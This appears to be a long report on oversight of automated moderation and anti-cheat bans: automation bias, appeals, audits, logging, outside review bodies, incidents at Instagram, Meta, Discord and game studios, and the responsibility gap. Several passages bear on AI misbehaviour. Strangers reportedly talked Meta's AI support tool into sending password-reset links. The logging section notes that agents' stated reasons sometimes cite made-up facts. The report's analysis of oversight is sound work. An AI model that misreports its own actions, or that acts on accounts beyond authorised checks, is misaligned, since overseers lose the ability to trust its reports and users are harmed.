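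The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. The effect was weak or absent when experts did something close to their own jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, analysts could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

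Moderators know their rules better than online workers do, which is a reason for some optimism. But they also decide hundreds of similar cases a day, and the evidence from radiologists shows that expertise only partly protects reviewers from missing the system's mistakes.

### Can oversight make a weak system look safe?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people seem unable to do the checking the policies expect of them (Green, 2022). As a result, he found, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because they give a "false sense of security" and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. Similarly, if a moderator approves a bad ban after a ten-second look, the company can blame the moderator.

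Green has made a similar point about Gmail account bans. The people who review these bans have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The plan would then need democratic approval.

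One reply is that "unable" is too strong, because people in the German experiment corrected nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions even with the worse display, and about three-quarters with the better one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

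Another reply is that weak review may still be better than none. In the earlier anti-cheat example, the system wrongly flagged 9,950 honest players. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 31% of rule-based errors, and reviewers who caught errors at that rate would spare about 3,100 of these players. But about one ban in eight would still be wrong, and the company could truthfully advertise that a person had approved every ban, so Green's worry is also correct.

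The second stage of Green's proposal is hard for game companies to copy because they have no democratic body to approve their systems, but the first stage is easier. A company that relies on reviewers can test them by planting cases in the review queue where the correct answer is known and the AI's recommendation is wrong. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 53% and 67%. The planted cases must not affect real players, and reviewers should know that these tests happen.

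### What reviewers need to disagree with the AI

A reviewer needs enough time to hear the evidence. A quota of 400 cases in an eight-hour shift leaves 72 seconds for each, and listening to the minute before an outburst takes nearly all of that. More time doesn't guarantee a careful review, though. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but slower participants did better once the analysis controlled for other differences.

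Reviewers should see the original recording, the teammates' reports and the player's record, because an AI-written summary may omit a fact that would clear the player. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they decide before seeing its recommendation. For a permanent ban, a reviewer could therefore listen to the clip and record a verdict before seeing the AI's conclusion. If the two differed, a second reviewer would decide. This process is too slow for mutes but practical for bans.

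Training should cover the company's rules and the system's typical mistakes, since general lessons about AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. New moderators could practise on old cases in which the AI was convincingly wrong.

Finally, reviewers need the power to reverse a penalty without asking the team that runs the AI. Even with that power, tired reviewers will approve penalties if approval takes one click and reversal takes a form and a written justification. Requiring one sentence of explanation for either decision removes the imbalance.

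Using a second AI as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. An AI that reviews bans therefore shouldn't see the first system's verdict either.

### What makes an appeal fair

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, Meta's outside review body, decided its first case about a permanent account ban. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* upheld the ban of an Instagram user who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The case drew more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost their own accounts. They described appeals that failed within moments and bans without any explanation. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's support service, and Meta had banned those too. The comments show where appeals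 go wrong, but not how common these problems are, because the commenters chose to write in.

The notice should give the player **a specific reason**, because a player learns almost nothing from the word "harassment" alone. It should identify the rule, the match and the words at issue, and state what part automation played. The Board also wants companies to disclose whether a government asked for the action.

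The Board says banned users must still be able to see the reasons for their ban and appeal it. For most players, a web form that requires an email address but no login would be enough. Some commenters had lost their accounts after strangers took them over. A thief may have changed the email address, so the form should also accept other proof of ownership, such as a purchase receipt.

On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta let people who appealed hate speech removals say what they had meant. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that Meta received more than seven million such appeals in February 2024, and that eight in ten users added context. Of those who did, one in three said the post was a joke and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. These figures show that people want to explain themselves, but they don't measure whether Meta's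 decisions improved.

During the war in Gaza, Meta's software removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. In a 2026 decision, the Oversight Board said an appeal isn't effective if the company runs the same process on the same inputs. The Board accepts AI in appeals but wants companies to prioritise human review of borderline cases, while EFF wants human moderators to decide every appeal. EFF's position is easy to defend for permanent bans. For a two-hour mute, using a different model that takes the player's explanation into account may be the only way to decide the appeal before the mute ends.

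EFF asks for prompt decisions on appeals but doesn't set a number of days. The deadline should depend on the penalty, because an answer on the eighth day comes too late to help someone serving a seven-day suspension. A company might allow itself 12 hours to decide an appeal against that suspension and three days for a permanent ban. If it misses the deadline, the penalty could lapse unless a named manager records why the player is dangerous.

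When an appeal overturns a decision, the company should also reverse the penalties that followed from it. Wrong removals can add strikes until an account is disabled, as the Board warned in 2024. If a player's third strike brings a 30-day ban and an appeal then clears the second strike, the company should reduce the ban to the penalty for two strikes. It should also restore lost rank, items and paid time, lift any hardware ban, remove matchmaking restrictions it placed on the player's friends, and correct the example in the AI's training data.

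### Overturn rates depend on who appeals

Platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. Roblox fully reversed about 11% of the account suspensions and terminations that EU users contested in 2025. Reversal rates depend heavily on who appeals and how carefully the company reviews their appeals, so the difference doesn't show that Roblox is nearly three times as accurate.

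In the anti-cheat example, the system banned 57,450 accounts, of which 9,950 belonged to honest players. Suppose 60% of the honest players and 20% of the 47,500 cheaters appeal. The company then receives 15,470 appeals, and perfect reviewers overturn the 5,970 that come from honest players. Those overturned bans make up 39% of appeals and 10% of all bans, but 17% of all bans were wrong. The other 3,980 honest players never appeal and stay banned.

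In every row below, the same 17% of bans are wrong.

| Honest players who appeal | Cheats who appeal | Wrongful bans that reviewers recognise | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | All | 5,970 | 39% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | All | 5,970 | 17% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | All | 2,985 | 56% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | Half | 2,985 | 19% | 5% |

The overturn rate matches the true error rate only in the second row, where honest players and cheats are equally likely to appeal. In the third row, a tedious appeal form discourages most people, so the overturn rate rises while the company corrects half as many mistakes. In the last row, reviewers defer to the AI, and a manager could wrongly take the lower overturn rate as a sign that the system is more accurate.

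The EU's independent dispute bodies hear from an even more selective group, users who know the bodies exist and think their case is worth the trouble. The bodies' rulings are better evidence about an individual case because the bodies are outside the company, but their overturn rates are weaker evidence about ordinary bans. Neither kind of rate includes users who gave up, or abuse that the system missed and nobody challenged.

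Appeals are more useful as a warning that the system is repeating a mistake. A Meta reviewer once added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed it wherever it appeared. According to the Oversight Board's 2024 paper, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took the case. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, the chance of ten successes in a row is about six in a million. An automatic alert after ten straight successes would have exposed the mistake more than 200 appeals earlier.

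### Auditing a random sample of bans

In a random audit, every ban has the same chance of review, whether or not the player complains. Suppose auditors re-examine 1,000 of the 57,450 bans and find that 173 were wrong. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.173 \times 0.827}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 15% and 20%. At ten minutes a case, the audit takes about 170 hours of work. Hearing the 15,470 appeals takes nearly 2,600 hours and gives a worse estimate. The audit can't replace the appeals, though, because it corrects only the bans in the sample.

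A sample large enough for the whole game can be too small for a group within it. If 5% of bans fall on players in internet cafés, where many people share a computer, the audit will include only about 50 of those bans, and the margin of error for that group will be around ten percentage points. The company should draw separate samples for groups in which it suspects more mistakes. In speech moderation, these include people who use smaller languages. According to leaked internal documents cited by EFF, Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. An average across all languages could hide that failure.

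Automation bias can also distort the audit. Auditors who know that every case ended in a ban may assume that the system had a good reason. If they miss half the wrongful bans, they will report an error rate of about 9% instead of 17%. Mixing in accounts that the system left alone and hiding its verdicts can help. Two auditors should judge each case independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

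### Looking for violations the system missed

An audit of bans can't find the 2,500 cheaters the system didn't ban. They make up about one in 4,000 of the 9.9 million unbanned accounts, so a random sample of 1,000 of those accounts would have a 78% chance of containing no cheaters.

The company can search where missed violations are more likely, such as among accounts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are 20,000 of these accounts, and 1,500 belong to cheats. Reviewing a sample of 1,000 would find about 75 cheats, enough to estimate the number in the whole group to within about 330. The company can also use the sample to estimate how many more cheats the system would catch at a slightly lower threshold.

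The system gives the other 1,000 cheats low scores because it doesn't recognise what they are doing. Speech poses the same problem. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, describes posts that use a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that can't detect this code could give such a post a very low score. Auditors therefore also need a sample of user reports that the system dismissed, and testers who try out new ways to cheat and insult people.

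People who report abuse need a way to challenge a refusal to act. In the Instagram case, Meta failed to review either threat promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board noted that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

### What to log

Appeals staff and auditors can't judge a decision that they can't reconstruct. Uber lost in court partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done. For each enforcement action, a company should keep:

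- the recording or text exactly as the system received it, with the surrounding conversation
- the versions of the rule, the instructions and the model, along with the score and the threshold
- every record the agent looked up and every tool it used, in order, including failed attempts
- the earlier offences that affected the penalty
- the name of any reviewer, the evidence that person opened, the time spent and the reason for the verdict
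- the notice, the appeal, its outcome and each consequence that the company reversed

The log has to store the model's original output, because running the model again may give a different answer. It should also keep the agent's stated reasons separate from the record of what it did. Those reasons sometimes cite made-up facts, so only the list of records the agent opened can show whether it checked the player's history. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

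The recordings would cost little to store. One minute of speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second is 120 kilobytes, so at 40,000 actions a day, with a minute saved for each, six months of audio would fit in less than one terabyte. Privacy is the harder constraint, since the log would contain bystanders' voices. A company could limit access to the people handling a case and delete the audio when the appeal period ends, while keeping the scores and version numbers for longer.

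To test the log, someone from another team could pick 20 bans a month and try to explain each one from the log alone.

### What the Oversight Board and EFF ask for

In March 2026, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, urged Meta to publish its test results. They also called for regular audits based on how the new AI systems perform in actual use, and for independent oversight during the change. They worried that language models would in effect decide what people may say, without human rights "necessarily at their core".

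The June decision added principles for reporting on account bans. Under these principles, companies should publish how many accounts they disable and under which rule, and separate bans for a single serious violation from bans for accumulated strikes. They should also report how many bans followed government requests and let readers break the figures down by region and language. This would be a clear improvement, but the principles don't include reporting the share of bans that were wrong.

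In October, the Oversight Board announced research on language models in content moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The research draws on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system and will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how companies should test and audit these models, when a case should go to a person, and how appeals should work.

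EFF's demands go further. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, make eight recommendations, two of which urge lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation or dictate how platforms design their systems. The other six are for companies:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how automation affects decisions
- audit regularly for bias, especially in smaller languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones
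- let users appeal and add context, with human moderators deciding promptly
- assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold vendors to the same principles and audit them

Taken literally, the first recommendation would rule out most voice moderation, but the others would still allow an AI to act alone. The recommendation on vendors is particularly useful for small studios, whose only information about accuracy often comes from the vendor.

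### How independent are the outside checks?

| Outside check | Who pays | What it can examine | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Cases it selects or Meta refers, and Meta's answers to its questions | Rulings on individual posts; its wider recommendations are advisory |
| EU dispute bodies | Mostly platforms, through fees | The case that a user brings | Nothing, because platforms may refuse to comply |
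| Yearly auditors of the largest EU platforms | The platform, which also chooses the auditor | Internal systems and records | A published report |
| Regulators and courts | Mainly the public | Internal records that they demand | Fines and orders |
| EFF and other campaigners | Mainly donors | Public evidence and users' accounts | Nothing directly |

The Board knows more about Meta's moderation than most outsiders, and it criticises the company openly. Its funding now runs through 2028, which gives it some security (Perez, 2026, *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*). But it depends on Meta to refer account bans, because its charter doesn't allow it to hear users' appeals about them. Meta chose the one account case the Board has decided, and that ban was easy to defend because the case involved explicit threats of violence. Meta also controls the Board's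 access to the new AI system, and the confidentiality of that access may limit what the Board can publish.

Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025. This figure, which comes from Meta itself, can overstate the Board's influence because a response can be a refusal. Some recommendations have had measurable effects. After an early case about a breast cancer awareness post, Meta improved its detection of such images. Over 30 days in 2023, this helped send to human reviewers 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed.

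Dispute bodies don't answer to the platform, but they have a reason to please users, who choose which body to approach. Auditors have a reason to please the company they examine, because it decides whether to hire them again. Regulators and courts are the most independent and powerful, but they are slow. For example, the Dutch regulator fined Uber in 2026 for conduct that had ended in 2022.

A company that wanted a stronger check could have an outside body review 1,000 randomly chosen bans a year, with their logs, and publish the error rate. The outside body would have to draw the sample itself, because the company could otherwise leave out embarrassing cases.

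## What has gone wrong when automated systems acted on accounts and players?

In several recent failures, users and journalists raised the alarm, in some cases weeks after the damage began. Audits should find such mistakes before they harm many people. The best-documented failure is from Instagram, where strangers used an AI support tool to take over accounts. Like an enforcement agent, the tool could act on accounts without a person's approval, though it wasn't enforcing rules. Meta had to report the breach to state authorities, so its cause, dates and size are unusually clear.

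### Instagram's account recovery tool

In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general urged Meta to act on a sharp rise in account takeovers and lockouts (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*). Two years later, Meta extended AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and let it reset passwords (404 Media, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*). The tool that failed, High Touch Support, let people who were locked out of Instagram request a password reset link by email.

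A password reset link should go only to an address that already belongs to the account. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company said the system had not properly checked this and had sent links to addresses that strangers supplied. A stranger could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code.

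News outlets reported two different totals, which seem to count different things. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) cites internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, of which hackers breached 20,000. Meta's letter to Nebraska counts only accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably been entered by an outsider. On the other 14,000 or so, someone probably requested or completed a reset but never got in, though Isaac and Tan don't define "affected".

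Meta calls its count of 20,225 an "upper bound" because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners. The clearest takeovers are the more than 3,500 accounts whose usernames the hackers changed.

The Maine listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. By then hackers had been sharing videos of the method for several days, and strangers had posted political messages from the dormant Obama White House account. Meta did not tell Nebraska whether it had found the flaw through its own monitoring or through outside complaints.

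Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the same day it learned of the problem. It also made the owners of potentially affected accounts prove their identity before logging in. Telling users took longer. Maine lists 19 June as the notification date, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported that Instagram had begun sending password-reset notices in the first week of June, while some people said the hijacking was still going on.

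Meta told Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. Isaac and Tan report that staff agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords. Meta told the two reporters that the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts had risen 30% in a year, partly because of its AI agents, so switching everything off would have hurt people too.

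Sources disagree about whether the AI was at fault. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) accepts Meta's distinction between the model and the checks around it, while 404 Media sees the case as proof of the "extreme risk" of handing critical functions to a chatbot. Meta's account of the bug is plausible, and a better language model would not have fixed a broken address check. But Meta had chosen to let anyone who opened a chat start a password reset for any account, with one check in another part of the software as the main safeguard. In March it had said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, and an obvious first test for a recovery tool is to request access to an account the tester doesn't own.

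Meta had also advertised that its AI could detect stolen accounts from a combination of clues, in a post quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A hijacker who reset the password and changed the username would have left some of those clues. Meta has not said publicly whether this detection was running on the hijacked accounts.

A delay would have limited the damage even with the bug in place. The system could have sent a warning to the old address and waited a day before accepting a link sent to a new one. Owners who still had their email could have objected, though people who were really locked out would have had to wait an extra day.

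### Users accused of child exploitation

Meta permanently disables an account after a single violation if it is severe enough, such as child sexual exploitation. On Instagram, it had no intermediate penalty for doubtful cases. The Oversight Board found that Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops users from broadcasting live, which people with fewer than about 1,000 followers can't do anyway.

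In 2025, users in several countries said Meta had banned them for child exploitation offences they had not committed. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old in Texas who wondered whether a photo of herself and a friend in bikini tops had triggered the ban. A woman in Massachusetts suspected the cause was a picture of herself with her first great-grandchild, according to Boston 25 News. Meta never told either woman which post had broken the rules.

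The public evidence doesn't establish what failed. Users blame AI, but Meta would not comment on that. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls AI or automation only the "likely" cause, and the entry's summary is machine-generated. In at least one case, a person made the mistake as well. A former teacher from London lost his Instagram account in May 2025, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed and confirmed the ban in June. Instagram apologised at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong.

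Nobody outside Meta knows how many people it wrongly banned. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition, though people could sign without having lost an account. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta falsely accused 6,350 people. At 0.1%, the number would be 635. The complaints to the BBC are compatible with either rate, and some may be unrelated to those removals.

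Users and reporters did most of the work of exposing the problem, and getting an account back often depended on them too.

| User | Time without the account | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| Man in Aberdeen | 29 days | Meta rejected his appeal, then restored the account within hours of a press enquiry |
| Woman in Texas | Just over two weeks | She appealed, and Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case |
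| Former teacher in London | About two months | A moderator confirmed the ban; Meta later reversed it, then banned him again |
| DJ in Calgary | About 130 days, with no answer yet | Meta had promised a reply in one to two days |

The first case comes from Arise News, the last from CTV News and the others from the BBC. Reporters choose striking cases, so these times aren't averages. Still, the quick reversals suggest that the mistakes were easy to see once somebody looked, and that the ordinary appeal had not made anybody look properly. A company might restore an account to avoid bad publicity, but probably not if it believed the account belonged to a child abuser.

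Meta banned some users again after restoring their accounts. It banned the London teacher a second time hours after the BBC asked about his first ban, and the new ban extended to Facebook. A Dutch shop owner, banned under a different rule, got her accounts back and lost the personal one again five minutes later. Whatever triggered the original bans may have remained in Meta's systems after it restored the accounts, but the company has not explained either case.

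In June 2025 Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups, but it denied a wider problem with accounts. It amended its child exploitation policy three times after 17 July without saying whether the changes were related to the complaints. A year later, many of the people who sent comments to the Oversight Board were still describing the same false accusation.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's independent dispute bodies, has rarely had the evidence to review an account ban properly. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts between June 2025 and March 2026. Over 5,000 fell within its remit, but platforms supplied the evidence it needed in fewer than 150 of those. Meta provided evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 cases, according to MyJoyOnline. When Appeals Centre Europe closed a case without the evidence it needed, it ruled for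 the user by default, but platforms can ignore these rulings.

The body overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. That rate is weak evidence about the rest, since platforms may find it easier to produce evidence for their strongest cases. The body also doesn't take disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so a user whose account was hacked and used to post such material would be excluded on both grounds.

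### Discord's temporary pause

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had a more cautious design. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. If an image looks similar, the software is supposed to pause the user's uploads until someone on the safety team has reviewed the image. A careful company would choose a similar temporary hold for a serious accusation.

From May 2026, a bug turned the pause into a ban. Reviewers found the images harmless and cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's count of about 8,200 accounts, plus another 200 over the first weekend of July. The 200 had posted pictures with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories.

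Users noticed the problem before Discord did. Complaints spread for about a week, and one user's post about the grid images drew wide attention, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgement to 7 July, so the earliest victims may have waited two months. Discord apologised, said it "should have caught this sooner" and promised better safeguards without describing them. It also said it had unbanned everyone affected, but other users disputed this in a note attached to its statement on X.

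Discord's matching software wrongly flagged a Minecraft inventory, the kind of mistake Discord expected it to make. Reviewers caught the mistake, but their decision never reached the part of the system that controlled accounts. The writer at Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that the inventory deserved a ban, and no reviewer had. Discord could have found the bug with a daily list of accounts that were still banned after a reviewer had cleared them. That list should always be empty, but the bug would have added about 130 accounts a day even if it began on 1 May.

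In an earlier incident, Discord's child safety filters themselves made the mistake. They wrongly flagged a harmless in-game announcement from the shooter Marvel Rivals, which led to a wave of permanent bans. Discord restored the accounts and gave their owners three months of its paid subscription, according to TechIssuesToday.

### Players banned for unusual equipment

Anti-cheat systems can act against an account when they detect forbidden software or tampering with the game. They also sometimes wrongly flag players as cheaters because their computers are unusual.

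In January 2025 NetEase, the maker of Marvel Rivals, admitted that it had banned honest players who used a compatibility layer, a program that lets Windows software run on another operating system (PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals admits that it accidentally banned some players* quotes the apology). They were using Wine and Proton to play on Linux and macOS, according to Player.One's *'Marvel Rivals' Dev Team Issues Apology After Mistakenly Banning Innocent Players*. Players alerted the company. NetEase identified the cause, listed the affected players and lifted their bans, but it gave no total, according to a news report reposted on the forum Sameteem. Push Square (2025) adds that the company promised to invest further in anti-cheat protection. It is unclear how long the bans lasted.

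In a similar case in October 2023, Valve's anti-cheat system banned Counter-Strike 2 players who had switched on a new feature in the chip maker AMD's graphics driver. The feature was meant to reduce the delay between a player's input and the picture, but it altered the running game's code, as many cheats do. Valve told players not to use the feature and promised to reverse the bans, and AMD withdrew the driver.

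Both cases involved conventional anti-cheat software, and both companies could have reduced the risk by testing new detection rules on legitimate but uncommon set-ups. Valve could hardly have tested a driver before it came out, but it could have run each new type of detection for a few days without banning anyone, to see what the flagged players had in common. Several hundred flags on the same brand of graphics card, all beginning on the day of a driver update, would have pointed to the driver.

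In early 2026 Embark Studios, which makes the shooter ARC Raiders, said that "certain players using accessibility peripherals are getting banned", as quoted by Insider Gaming. These devices help disabled people play. The studio said it was working on the problem, but the report doesn't include the number of bans or a technical cause. The devices may send inputs in patterns that resemble those of a cheating device. Because so few players use them, an average accuracy figure would hide the problem.

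Attackers can also exploit an enforcement system to punish other people. In October 2024 Activision said it had disabled a workaround in Call of Duty's anti-cheat system that had affected a small number of legitimate accounts, and had restored those accounts. A hacker later claimed to have used the flaw to get thousands of honest players banned. Activision published no figure that would resolve the discrepancy.

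The makers of the online role-playing game Old School RuneScape banned a large number of accounts for botting (letting a program play), then found through internal checks that some of the bans were wrong. In a statement reproduced by DevTrackers, the team blamed human error. It also said that players can't appeal some kinds of ban because false positives are "incredibly unlikely". That reasoning covers mistakes by the detection software, but however good the software is, staff can still ban innocent people by selecting the wrong group of accounts.

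### Models, permissions and broken links

The incidents had different causes, so no single control would have prevented them all.

| Incident | Where the failure lay | Control that would have limited it | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account recovery, 2026 | Broad permission to start resets, and a broken check in a linked system | Warning to the old address and a day's delay | How Meta found the flaw |
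| Meta's child exploitation bans, 2025 | Slow or ineffective appeals; the original error may lie with AI, people or both | Temporary suspension, and a notice naming the post | The cause and the number of people |
| Discord image bans, 2026 | A broken link between human review and account controls | Daily list of cleared accounts that are still banned | Whether everyone is back |
| Marvel Rivals, 2025 | Detection that mistook lawful software for cheats | Tests on uncommon set-ups | The number of bans and how long they lasted |
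| Call of Duty, 2024 | Detection that outsiders could trigger against others | Attempts by the company's own testers to get an honest account banned | The number of bans |
| ARC Raiders, 2026 | Probably detection | Tests with accessibility devices | Nearly everything else |
| Old School RuneScape | Human error in a mass ban | Internal checks, which worked, but before the ban | The number of wrong bans |

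A more accurate model would not have prevented the Instagram takeovers. At Discord it would have sent fewer innocent people into the faulty process, but the bug would still have banned the rest. These two failures have the clearest explanations, which may make software bugs look like a larger share of the problem than they are. A company can describe a bug, fix it and report how many people it affected. When a model misjudges people, the company has no single incident to announce and may not know how many people were affected.

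Limits on the total number of actions might not have helped in either case. The Instagram breaches averaged about 460 a day. If the tool normally handled, say, 10,000 resets a day, that would be an increase of less than 5%, well within ordinary variation. Alarms that count events that should never happen would have worked better, because they don't require an estimate of normal daily activity. Instagram should have sent no reset links to addresses outside the account's records, and Discord should have had no banned accounts that its own reviewers had cleared.

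Mistakes with a single technical cause are also much easier to undo. Discord and NetEase could identify everyone affected and lift the bans together, including those of people who never complained. Meta seems to have corrected its exploitation bans one at a time, so the result depended on who appealed and who knew a journalist. To reverse them in bulk, Meta would have to search its internal logs for what the wrongful cases had in common, such as one version of a classifier or one kind of family photograph.

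None of the game companies has blamed a language model or an AI agent for these bans, but none has described its detection in enough detail to rule one out. Studios have a fair reason for secrecy, because cheaters study whatever they disclose. Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026), a note from an American law firm, adds that players who sue may demand internal discussions of false positives, training practices and earlier inconsistencies. The firm advises studios to review how long they keep moderation records and how they document appeals. A studio worried about lawsuits might write less down, but then it could not show that a disputed ban was correct.

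Much of what the public knows about the Instagram failure comes from disclosures required by data breach laws. Maine requires companies to report how many people a breach affected, when it happened, when they discovered it and when they notified those people. A wrongful ban isn't a data breach, so Meta filed no such report about the people it accused of exploiting children.

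## Who should answer when an automated action is wrong?

Suppose a game company buys a voice moderation model from a vendor. The model scores what players say, and when a score is above 0.97, the company's AI agent bans the player for seven days. Between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. it usually bans about 400 players, and for simplicity we assume they all deserve it. One Tuesday at 1 a.m. the vendor installs a new version of the model, which gives higher scores to the same speech. By 7 a.m. the agent has banned 3,400 players, 3,000 of them wrongly.

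Several earlier decisions made this possible:

- The vendor described the new scoring in a notice but sent it to an employee who had left the company.
- When the company launched the agent in March, its engineers set it to accept new versions of the model automatically.
- In May a manager with a cost target cancelled a test that ran the same thousand clips through the model at 2 a.m. every night. This saved $500 a month.
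- In August the head of risk raised the cap on bans from 120 to 600 an hour during a wave of abuse, then forgot to lower it. The new version led to about 570 bans an hour, so the cap never stopped the agent.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the error? | The vendor's engineers, and the people at the company who accepted updates automatically, cancelled the test and left the cap high |
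| Who had authority over it? | The head of trust and safety, who chooses the model; the head of risk, who sets the cap; the operations manager on duty, who can stop the agent |
| Who must explain it? | One named person at the company |
| Who must repair the harm? | The company, whatever it later recovers from the vendor |

A company will handle the incident badly if it doesn't separate the questions of who caused the error, who could have stopped it, and who must repair the harm. If it waits to find out who caused the error before it repairs the harm, 3,000 innocent players stay banned while engineers compare logs. The manager on duty could have stopped the agent but did not cause the fault, which came partly from a vendor with no authority over any player's account.

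Whether anyone deserves blame is a further question. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison. She causes her colleagues' deaths, but we wouldn't condemn her as we would if she had dropped it on purpose. She can still deserve blame for neglecting the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

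### Is there a responsibility gap?

When a machine learns for itself, it may be unfair to blame anyone for its errors. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as described; otherwise, the manufacturer does.

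A learning machine changes its behaviour as it is used, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and the operator gave no wrong command. Adding a human supervisor often doesn't help, because the machine may be too fast to follow or know more than the supervisor. The machine may also have been built because supervisors are too scarce or expensive. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

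His point about supervision fits voice chat well, since no company could pay people to listen to all of it. His point about learning fits less well, because a moderation model usually stays the same between releases and people decide when to release a new one. Every step that led to the 3,000 bans was a decision or an oversight by somebody who could have acted differently.

The main reply to Matthias is that people choose to use these systems and set their limits. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares these people to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver cannot control the car during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew the risk and chose to drive. On this view, a person is responsible if they helped cause the harm, made a considered choice, and knew or should have known what could follow. A gap in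 responsibility can still remain, according to the chapter, when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

A company that bans everyone above a threshold of 0.97 can expect up to three wrongful bans in every hundred, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Machine Learning for Science (2021) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 30%. That person has chosen to get wet occasionally and can't blame the forecast. The Amsterdam court in the X case held that setting a system's parameters is not a human decision about any individual user. The ruling is compatible with holding the people who set the parameters responsible for the rule.

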